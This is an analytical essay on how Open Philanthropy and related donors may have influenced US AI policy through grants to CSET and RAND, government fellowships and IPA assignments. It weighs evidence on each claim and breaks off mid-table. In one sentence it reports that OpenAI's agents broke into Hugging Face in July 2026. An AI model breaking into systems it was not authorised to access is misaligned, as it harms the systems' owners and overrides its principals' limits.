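Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviews three ways of measuring influence, each prone to different errors. One, called preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. This method can detect secret lobbying because it relies on the outcome, and researchers can apply it to many decisions at once. But a group that merely agreed with the government also scores well, so Dür expects the method to overestimate influence. Davis's argument that the chip controls carried longtermists' stamp of approval is evidence of this type.

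The method can also miss influence. In a study of the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored well below the European Union and Japan. Dür suggests that the method put the United States at a disadvantage because US preferences were extreme. An actor with extreme preferences can move an agreement a long way and still end up far from what it wanted. A group may also appear to have failed when it has prevented its opponents from getting an outcome that would have been worse for it.

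Another approach is to ask people who they think has influence. This is relatively easy, and respondents can take account of every channel, but the answers measure reputation. On European trade policy, NGOs and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence. When sceptics and admirers credit effective altruists with changing the debate on AI in Washington, their statements are also evidence of reputation.

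Process tracing directly examines the steps between lobbying and outcome. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, which argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act. Cowles relied on evidence that the group had access to key decision-makers, that its ideas appeared in their decisions, and that its activities coincided with the revival of European integration. By Collier's standards, these are mostly hoop and straw-in-the-wind tests, because one would expect to find the same evidence even if governments had reached the same conclusion independently.

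Dür thinks that process tracing is more likely to underestimate influence, because researchers can mistake a lack of sources for a lack of influence. They also rely heavily on interviews, in which groups tend to claim an impact and officials tend to deny it, and they have no agreed standard for what counts as a lot of influence. For example, an oil companies' forum successfully opposed a European fund to compensate victims of oil pollution, but one researcher judged the forum not particularly influential because its success concerned only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential. The same argument could arise over an AI chip threshold, since a technical detail can determine which products a company may sell.

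Because the methods have opposite biases, Dür recommends combining them, though he offers no rule for deciding between them when their results disagree. Even a combination can miss influence over the choice of officials. If a group helps someone who shares its views get a government post, it doesn't have to lobby that person later, and comparing the official's views before and after the appointment will show no change. The critics' complaints about fellowships and appointments are partly about this kind of influence.

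### Helping people who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time on politicians who already agree with them. If they were trying to change minds or buy votes, undecided politicians would be better targets. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbying is mainly a subsidy to the work of allies. Members of Congress care about many issues but have little time, staff or expertise for each. A lobbyist specialises in one, and can give allies policy analysis, intelligence about which colleagues are wavering, and help with tasks such as drafting speeches and amendments.

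In the model, a legislator's time works like a household budget, and any time saved is divided among all issues in the usual proportions. Suppose a lobbyist does ten hours of work that a legislator had planned to do anyway. A legislator who gives half their time to the lobbyist's issue will spend five more hours on it, while one who gives it a tenth of their time will spend only one more. The lobbyist therefore adds the most time to the issue by helping its strongest allies.

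A lobbyist gains even more by tying the help to the legislator's own effort, as a charity does with a matching grant. Suppose the lobbyist offers one hour of work for every five the legislator spends on the issue. A legislator who continues to spend 50 hours on it receives ten more hours of work on it, and none of the help goes to other causes. If the offer makes the issue attractive enough, the legislator will also move time away from other work. Hall and Deardorff point out that nobody may know which issue lost that time, because it was so far down the list that the staff might never have reached it.

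The model also explains why legislators welcome think tanks that have no campaign money or votes to offer. Hall and Deardorff still expect some persuasion, mainly when a legislator has weak views, the matter will go to a public vote and the result is in doubt. They built their theory to fit patterns that others had found, and left most of its predictions for later researchers to test. The theory is also about legislators, whereas agency officials wrote the chip controls. But an agency can also be short of time and technical staff, and someone whose salary an outside funder pays is almost literally a subsidy.

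A subsidy makes it harder to separate influence from agreement, because officials can favour a policy and still be unable to adopt it without help. They may have wanted chip controls for years but lacked the engineers to write workable ones. If a think tank supplied the engineers, its money had a direct causal influence on the outcome, even though it changed no one's mind.

Defenders need to show not only that officials already believed in a policy, but also that they had the people, knowledge and political support to carry it out. Critics need to show that the help made a difference, because an official who accepts free research may save only a few days on a rule that was coming anyway.

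### A checklist of evidence

The same six kinds of evidence are worth looking for in any case, including the October 2022 controls.

| Evidence | What one would expect under direct influence | What one would expect under a shared conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The network makes its proposal before officials commit themselves, and the policy advances after contact. | Officials commit themselves first, or an outside event explains the date. |
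| Text reuse | The policy contains the network's unusual definitions, thresholds or even mistakes, and earlier drafts do not. | The wording is standard among specialists, comes from an older common source or affects only details. |
| Internal records | Drafts change after contact, and officials privately cite the network's work as a reason. | Officials cite other reasons, or use the network's work to support a choice they have already made. |
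| Officials' prior views | Officials opposed the policy or had no view, or they wanted it but could not carry it out without help. | Officials already wanted the policy and had the means to carry it out. |
| Opposition overcome | Supporters of the policy were losing until the network supplied arguments, allies or labour. | There was little opposition, or officials overcame it with their own resources. |
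| What happens when access ends | The policy stalls, weakens or disappears, although officials' other reasons for it remain. | Officials without ties to the network keep the policy or extend it. |

Timing works best as a hoop test, which can rule out influence but not confirm it. A proposal that came too late cannot have caused the original decision. Even a long record of earlier advocacy is weak evidence of influence, because an institute that recommends a policy every year will have recommended it shortly before the government acts.

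Text reuse can be very strong evidence of where a rule's content came from, particularly if officials copied a mistake. It is much weaker evidence of why the rule exists, since officials who have already decided to act will look for definitions they can use. Internal records are better evidence of their reasons, but officials write some of them to justify a decision to colleagues or courts. Drafts and private messages from before the decision deserve more weight than a public explanation issued afterwards.

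Opposition within government shows whether officials needed outside help. If the commerce and defence departments disagreed about a rule, and one won after receiving an outside analysis that answered the other's main objection, the analysis may have been decisive even though nobody on the winning side changed their mind. If every department already supported a policy, advocates had less to do, although outside experts might still have made it more precise or led to its adoption sooner.

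A loss of access is the closest thing to an experiment, but other things usually change at the same time. A new president may remove the network's allies and also have other reasons to reverse their policies. Access can also end formally while personal contacts continue. Betsill observed that NGOs do not lose influence when negotiators restrict their access. Rietig replies that this holds only for NGOs that already know government delegates well enough to get around the restrictions. If a policy survives the loss of access, that does not prove the network was unnecessary at the start, because a new government may keep a rule it would never have written itself.

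## Reading the grant records

Open Philanthropy published a record of each grant, with the amount and usually a date and purpose, so those records are the place to start when checking who paid whom. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy list many of the same grants on separate websites, so a researcher who combines the two lists will count some money twice. Searching by recipient can also mix grants for different projects, because the listed recipient may be a parent institution. A search for "Georgetown" finds both CSET's grants, which Georgetown University received, and the $246,564 that Open Philanthropy gave the university in December 2021 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy.

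### CSET and the $97 million

CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The grant pages show a slightly higher total of $101.92 million. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* records $55 million in January 2019 to launch the centre. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures lists another $38.92 million that August.

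The Examiner probably missed the $8 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the last grant as $42 million, which makes exactly $97 million when added to the original $55 million. The mistake is small and, if anything, understates how much CSET relied on one donor.

The dates are more misleading than the total. The first grant covered five years and the last covered three, so CSET did not have all this money to spend by the end of 2021. If it spent those two grants at an even rate and had used up the $8 million, it would have spent about $64 million by the October 2022 controls.

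CSET also had other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a two-year grant for the centre's CyberAI programme, which Ben Buchanan directed before working in the White House. A critic who traces Buchanan's ideas to Moskovitz's money therefore has to consider Hewlett's too.

### Money before and after CSET took positions

Open Philanthropy awarded the $55 million before CSET had taken any positions, so the grant cannot have been a reward for supporting chip controls. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the grant don't suggest a plan to hold back China either. It agreed with a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that national-security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. It thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous. It also worried that CSET might draw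 attention to AI and prompt regulation too early.

Open Philanthropy published these reasons after CSET's staff had reviewed the page, so they deserve less weight than reasons given in a private memo. Still, anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy founded CSET to get chip controls has to explain why it warned against the attitude that critics now associate with those controls.

A donor can influence an institution by choosing the people who run it, without giving them instructions. Open Philanthropy knew CSET's founders well. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked for Open Philanthropy, which also believed that Jason Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. One of CSET's original goals was to prepare staff and students for key roles in the policy community. CSET was likely to produce work that its funder found sensible, even if the funder never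 commented on a draft.

The August 2021 grant is different because CSET had a track record by then. Dewey Murdick, who had succeeded Matheny as director, told The Hoya that the grant was "a huge tangible validation" of the centre's work and its effects on policy. A critic can reasonably infer that Open Philanthropy approved of CSET's work as a whole. But CSET had published more than 120 reports, on topics from military AI to robotics patents, and the grant doesn't show which of them the funder liked.

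Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, and CSET got its second-largest grant five months later.

### RAND's grants came later

Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records a $5.5 million gift in April 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records a larger gift in October 2023. Further gifts followed, and the record of the last one listed below comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND* (2026), which copies entries from the funder's database.

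| Date | Amount | Stated use | Where recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
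| Later in 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |

These gifts total $42 million, and all came after October 2022. They therefore fail a hoop test for the original chip controls, since money RAND received in 2023 cannot have paid for work on a rule BIS had already issued. They could matter for later policies, because RAND had received about $29.5 million of the total by January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule.

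Most of the money went to RAND for Matheny to allocate, so Open Philanthropy seems to have been backing his judgment more than any particular study. This supports the critics' claim that CSET and RAND belong to one network, but it is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy controlled what RAND's researchers concluded.

One funder's database can also miss money from the rest of the network. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $1 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Recipients' disclosures help fill such gaps. For example, the research institute Epoch AI lists every donation it receives of at least $70,000 in *Funders*, which anyone can compare with the donors' records.

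### What a grant pays for

Open Philanthropy's predecessors made a much smaller grant to RAND in 2014, for a report on the consequences of legalising cannabis in Vermont. State law required the report, but officials could find only $20,000 for it. A RAND researcher thought a useful report would cost at least $123,000, so Good Ventures supplied the other $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* credits the grant only with improving the report. It explains that somebody would certainly have written one anyway, but that the researchers would have been cheaper and presumably less experienced.

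Critics of CSET need to make the same comparison. Without the launch grant, CSET probably would not have existed in 2019. It is much harder to say whether a given CSET paper on chips would have existed, because the two 2021 grants were for general support, which can pay for chip research, biotechnology research or rent.

A grant tied to a topic may not solve this problem, because the recipient can move its own money elsewhere. Suppose an institute plans to spend $1 million of its own money on chips and $1 million on biotechnology. A donor then gives it $500,000 that it must spend on chips. If the institute moves $500,000 of its own money from chips to biotechnology, the chip programme will be no larger than planned, and the grant will in effect have paid for biotechnology. To find out whether this happened, a researcher would need the institute's budgets from before and after the grant.

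Even a grant that clearly paid for new work on a policy would not show that any official read the work. Open Philanthropy's leaders do believe their grants have affected policy. The Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* (2025) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in 2024 that without its grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" on systems such as ChatGPT. Berger has inside knowledge, but he also has an obvious reason to think the money was well spent.

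### The $43 billion machine

In late April 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a report with far larger totals. The report's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic. It estimates that the network has spent $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion. It puts the network's political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8 per cent of it to Democrats.

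The $5.9 billion includes all $3.9 billion that Coefficient Giving had granted, across every cause. Coefficient has spent more on global health than on anything else, and by November 2025 it had granted a little over $580 million for AI safety, according to the Associated Press. Coacci (2025) reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that the Malaria Consortium has received at least $300 million, Evidence Action $200 million and Helen Keller International $100 million. These three health charities alone received about as much as Bull Moose counts as political giving.

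Yet in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective Altruists*, Bull Moose's president, Aiden Buzzetti, said that the groups had spent a total of $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That total includes money for treating malaria, which is not a left-wing cause. The other $2 billion presumably comes mostly from the other donors in the summary, who include Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Both could have supported Democrats for reasons unrelated to AI.

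Accounts of the $611 million differ, which makes it harder to interpret. Bull Moose's summary treats all of it as political giving and applies the 99.8 per cent Democratic share to the whole sum. The New York Post reported that the money went to candidates, political groups that hide their donors and AI safety organisations, and applied the percentage to the money given to candidates. Buzzetti's press release applies it to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. If a substantial part of the $611 million went to AI safety nonprofits, 99.8 per cent of the total cannot have gone to Democrats.

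The $37.8 billion is an estimate of money that Anthropic's founders may give away in future. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gave the same figure by March and explained the calculation. All seven founders had pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, each held roughly 1.8 per cent of the company, and investors valued the company at $380 billion, so each pledge was worth about $5.4 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the combined value had risen to nearly $80 billion by October, but that Anthropic described the pledge in its own filing as voluntary and revocable. A pledge to give money away also doesn't show that the money will go to politics. Transformer expected some to reach political campaigns and some to pay for mosquito nets.

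Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises both the report and the Post's coverage of it. The blog compares the report to a detective's board covered in red string, and calls its page on links to China "pretty weak". It points out that Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group, without telling readers that the group belongs to a campaign whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI. In Pixel Envy's view, Bull Moose was right to describe a proxy war over AI policy but didn't admit its own part in it.

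These connections are a good reason to check Bull Moose's figures, though they don't make the figures wrong. The more serious problem is that the totals combine future pledges, health grants and political donations, so a reader can learn very little from them about how much the network spent on AI policy.

### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

The conflict-of-interest argument depends less on grant totals. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Matheny and Buchanan entered the Biden administration around the same time. Buchanan later worked on chip restrictions, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. The Washington Examiner reports that some people see a conflict of interest in this. In 2024, the Republican senator Ted Cruz named Moskovitz in a letter arguing that AI fellows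 in government might be serving their organisations' funders.

The simplest version of the argument, that Open Philanthropy created CSET to protect Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, can't be right, because it made its $55 million grant two years before Anthropic's first funding round. Moskovitz did hold the stake when CSET received its August 2021 grant. But chip controls would help any American AI company that competes with Chinese ones, including OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it was a little-known nonprofit.

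A conflict of interest can exist even if it changes nobody's behaviour. But Moskovitz, who held the investment, was not the one making government decisions. Critics would need to show that his interest reached officials through CSET, or that the officials themselves stood to gain. The Examiner accepts that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

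The Examiner reports that Moskovitz transferred the Anthropic stake, then worth about $500 million, to charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. According to Coacci, a nonprofit vehicle now holds the stake and will reinvest the returns. The transfer removed the prospect of personal profit, but it came more than two years after the October 2022 controls. It also gave the charity a direct interest in Anthropic's success, since a higher share price means more money for grants.

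Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, put the stake at more than $7.7 billion in a social media post that September. He argued that nonprofits funded from it cannot judge the company independently, and said METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations in order to stay impartial. This answers the payroll charge, but not the concern about funding from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares.

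Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the opposite complaint. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore and Bass could both be right if Coefficient paid for warnings that make Anthropic look responsible and avoided campaigns that might stop it. But a funder could also reject PauseAI US because it thinks protests don't work. Elmore's accusation would have stronger support if organisations that Coefficient already funded lost their grants after proposing rules that would cost Anthropic money.

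Moskovitz's statements do not sound like those of an investor promoting Anthropic. As the company went public on 19 November 2026, the New York Times reported that he had repeatedly said both AI and Anthropic were advancing too fast for society to control. The newspaper also reported that he had been a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Jacobine (2026) quotes the article in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

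### Do grants discourage dissent?

Some effective altruists worry that researchers will keep quiet about Anthropic, or about policies their funders favour, for fear of losing their next grant. Others worry about the donors, and Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, quotes a forum user who expects donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

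This kind of pressure is difficult to detect because a researcher who drops a critical paper leaves the same public record as one who never had a criticism to make. Transformer points out that many people at the organisations that monitor Anthropic share its employees' worldview, so they might agree with the company even if their salaries came from somewhere else.

CSET did publish dissent. In December 2024 its analyst Jack Corrigan argued against concentrating federal policy on AI systems that need enormous amounts of compute. Corrigan wrote that only the largest technology companies could build such systems, and that backing these systems alone might stifle the rest of the American industry and leave the country open to surprises from China. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some American rivals and, by its own account, needed far less compute.

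Jacob Davis, who had accused CSET of directing the chip controls, dismissed the article in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*. Davis wrote that CSET's core group had promoted a compute-first policy for years and was using Corrigan for a disingenuous "hedging of its bets". Davis has a point about timing, because the article appeared more than two years after the October 2022 controls. But Davis acknowledges that Corrigan had been recommending more attention to talent since 2021. If agreement with CSET's funder proves that the funder controls it, and disagreement proves that it is hedging, nothing CSET publishes could count against the charge.

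Corrigan's article is good evidence that CSET did not forbid criticism of an idea popular among its own alumni. It is weaker evidence about chip controls themselves, because someone can oppose a federal bet on giant models and still want to keep advanced chips from China. Readers also can't tell from one published dissenter how many others held back.

The form of a grant probably matters here. Murdick told The Hoya that the 2021 money gave CSET more freedom to look for important problems, as one would expect from several years of general support. An institute that relies on short project grants has more reason to avoid annoying its donor, although even CSET would eventually have needed a renewal.

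### Funding and the AI stock market

AI safety has far more money now than when CSET began. Open Philanthropy had given the field $580 million over about a decade by November 2025, while Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 alone. Individual grants have grown too. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, received $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025.

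Much larger sums may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that spending a tenth of that each year would come to around $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That total is for all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety or policy. Anthropic has since listed, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand.

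Anthropic has also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and ruled out using that equity for lobbying or political donations (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The restriction does not cover what its founders and employees give.

Stan argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. OpenAI hired Redwood to help investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Berger says that Redwood and similar groups would not exist without philanthropy. Redwood's $36 million came a year before Anthropic's listing, so today's scrutiny did not depend on a listing. But if the next round of grants comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI shares, a fall in their price would leave less money for checking the companies' work.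 Nonprofits funded this way would have a financial reason to hope that AI companies prosper, even if they took no money from them directly.

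## Fellowships, secondments and access to officials

Officials can ignore a think tank's report more easily than a colleague who attends their meetings and drafts their documents. Many complaints about longtermist donors are therefore about people whom outside organisations select, train or pay to work in government for a year or two. Some arrive through fellowships, and others under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, which allows universities and certain nonprofits to lend employees to federal agencies.

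### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute's fellowship follows the usual steps. Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and complete a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows train part-time for a few months, then look for a host in government or at a think tank. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but fellows decide where to apply and hosts decide whom to accept. Horizon then pays the salary, which starts at $130,000 for most mid-career fellows, and the host supervises and directs the work.

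An IPA assignment begins with a written agreement between a federal agency and the person's employer. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, does not have to approve it. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* explains that the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, and that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. Assignments last up to two years, and the agency can extend them for two more. People on assignment may lead projects, but they cannot appraise or discipline federal staff. Conflict-of-interest law bars them from working on matters in which they, their families or their home organisations have a financial interest.

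The House of Representatives has its own rules for fellows, although some press accounts treat fellows in Congress as IPA assignments too. The House generally forbids private money for official work, but it makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* gives the example of a scientist whom a drug company pays to spend a year with the Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept the scientist's help, but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company. According to the manual, the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people who are not its employees. The Senate, where several of the fellows in this dispute worked, sets its own rules.

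These restrictions work best against people who stand to make money. But a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may want a law that earns them nothing, so a fellow could avoid every financial conflict and still promote the donor's cause.

### Open Philanthropy's first fellows

Horizon grew out of a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy. According to the 2021 announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the programme aimed to bring more people into work that combined American policy with Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities. One selection criterion was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, the organisers said that fellows would have much the same experience as in older programmes, but that Open Philanthropy was especially keen to select people who shared its focus on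 the long-term effects of a few technologies. They also said that much of the value would come from helping fellows into careers that included government work.

The $2.9 million usually described as Horizon's seed grant appears to have funded this pilot. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 in January 2022 for individual fellows, some of their hosts and other costs. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the pilot, then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit to continue the work.

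Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, including CSET. The five in government worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate subcommittee on space and science, the federal cybersecurity agency, the Pentagon's policy office and the health department. None went to the Commerce Department, which issued the October 2022 chip controls, so the pilot is unlikely to explain them.

Open Philanthropy loosened the selection criteria for the second cohort of its Technology Policy Fellowship. It asked for an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, or relevant experience or expertise. Someone who thought fears of an AI catastrophe were exaggerated could have met that standard. Horizon now says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Critics who say the donor chose people for their views therefore have good evidence about the first cohort but weaker evidence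 about later ones.

### Politico's report and Horizon's reply

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the defence, state and homeland security departments and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

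Lazzaro accused Open Philanthropy of wielding influence "covertly". But Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship publicly, and the grant record lists every fellow in the first cohort and their host.

The conflict-of-interest argument is more serious. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so critics suspected its fellows would favour rules that suited those companies. They also feared a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that the AI industry was putting its own people in Congress to write AI laws.

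Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon took no policy positions and that Open Philanthropy had always been "really hands-off". He said that fellows and hosts decided what to work on, and that Horizon refused money from donors who seemed to want particular policies in return. As for the fellows from AI companies, he said that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

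This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy tells fellows what to write. It is a less convincing answer to concerns about selection, since a donor who helps decide which experts reach an office has less need to instruct them afterwards. Zwetsloot also said that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one of several funders, and Horizon did have others. But Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

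The fellows have worked for both parties and differed in their views. The Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation of AI. A critic could reply that a network needs allies in both parties if it wants lasting influence, but the essays are evidence against strict ideological control.

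### Ben Buchanan's move to the White House

Ben Buchanan joined the White House on an IPA assignment. He was directing CSET's CyberAI project when Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, recruited him to help with the administration's AI policy. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner obtained documents about the assignment under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them in April 2026.

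Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funding, but on this evidence taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time in government, contrary to the claim that a donor paid the salary of the official behind Biden's chip policy.

Besides salary, a job to return to can tie someone to an old employer. OPM says that an assignment agreement should guarantee the employee's old job or a comparable one. An academic who expects to return has some reason not to upset the university or a donor it depends on. The same is true of any professor on leave, though, and nothing the Examiner reported suggests that this incentive affected Buchanan's advice.

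The documents give critics better evidence about who did the hiring. Once Matheny was in the White House, he could bring in Buchanan, a senior colleague from CSET, the institute he had founded. This was not improper, since OPM expects government managers to initiate IPA assignments, but it shows how one appointment can lead to another without further action by a donor. A researcher studying how CSET's people gained access should therefore ask why the administration chose Matheny, as well as how Buchanan followed.

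Buchanan told the Examiner that he had carefully followed the law and the ethics rules, that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. His account of the chain of command fits how such assignments normally work, and it is a reasonable reply to the claim that Moskovitz or CSET gave him orders. But the senior staff included Matheny until June 2022, and two former CSET colleagues could bring similar ideas to the White House without taking instructions from anyone outside it.

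### Ted Cruz's letters and the British parallel

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation how they had staffed their work on AI, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given federal agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House said in April that agencies had met every deadline so far, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that outside groups had supplied other staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA).

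The small number of new hires is weak evidence for this. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in full, Cruz acknowledged that agencies could also have postponed other projects or given existing employees more work. He asked the foundation for the names and duties of people on IPA assignments and similar programmes, and for copies of their agreements.

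Cruz claimed that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the defence and commerce departments. He also said that Eric Schmidt had used the IPA to fund associates' jobs in the White House science office. His footnotes for these claims cite Politico and the New York Post, so the letters do not independently confirm the press reports.

He then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from inside the administration. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Schmidt had once run Google, but neither was running a large AI company in 2024. Payments from a rich individual may be objectionable too, but they don't show that a company was behind them.

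Cruz also described IPA staff as a way for agencies to get talent "at no cost", but the same letter mentions that the National Science Foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions. As Buchanan's case also shows, an IPA assignment doesn't identify who is paying, so a critic has to find each person's agreement.

His complaint about transparency was better founded. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that in 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the IPA. Without that number, nobody can say whether AI safety groups supply an unusual share of these staff. OPM encourages agencies to use such assignments more.

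Cruz wrote again that September to ask RAND about its role in the executive order, as the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reported. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had also lobbied American lawmakers and officials, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). In November Cruz wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether the centre should have registered as a foreign agent.

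Reporters had already made a similar argument about Britain. In September 2023 Politico reported that Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping the AI plans of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The following month *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) cited Politico's coverage of groups linked to effective altruism in Britain and America. Open Philanthropy had said in 2021 that if it backed a similar fellowship abroad, Britain was perhaps the most likely place. The resemblance between the two countries is weak evidence of influence, because both governments were reacting to the release of ChatGPT and hearing from many of the same experts. The evidence would be stronger if British policy had changed after the network gained access there and a similar government without such contacts had not changed its policy.

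### Fellows funded by technology companies

AI companies have used fellowships too. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported for Politico on six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed in the Senate that October. AAAS has run science fellowships for about 50 years, but it put this one together in two months. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. He pitched it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, then asked friends at AI companies for money.

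The arrangement was close to Open Philanthropy's pilot, but the details differ in ways that matter for the conflict-of-interest argument.

| | Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows | Ben Buchanan's IPA assignment | AAAS's 2023 AI fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected them | Open Philanthropy chose the candidates, and hosts chose among them. | Matheny recruited Buchanan from inside the White House. | AAAS chose them and said the companies had no say. |
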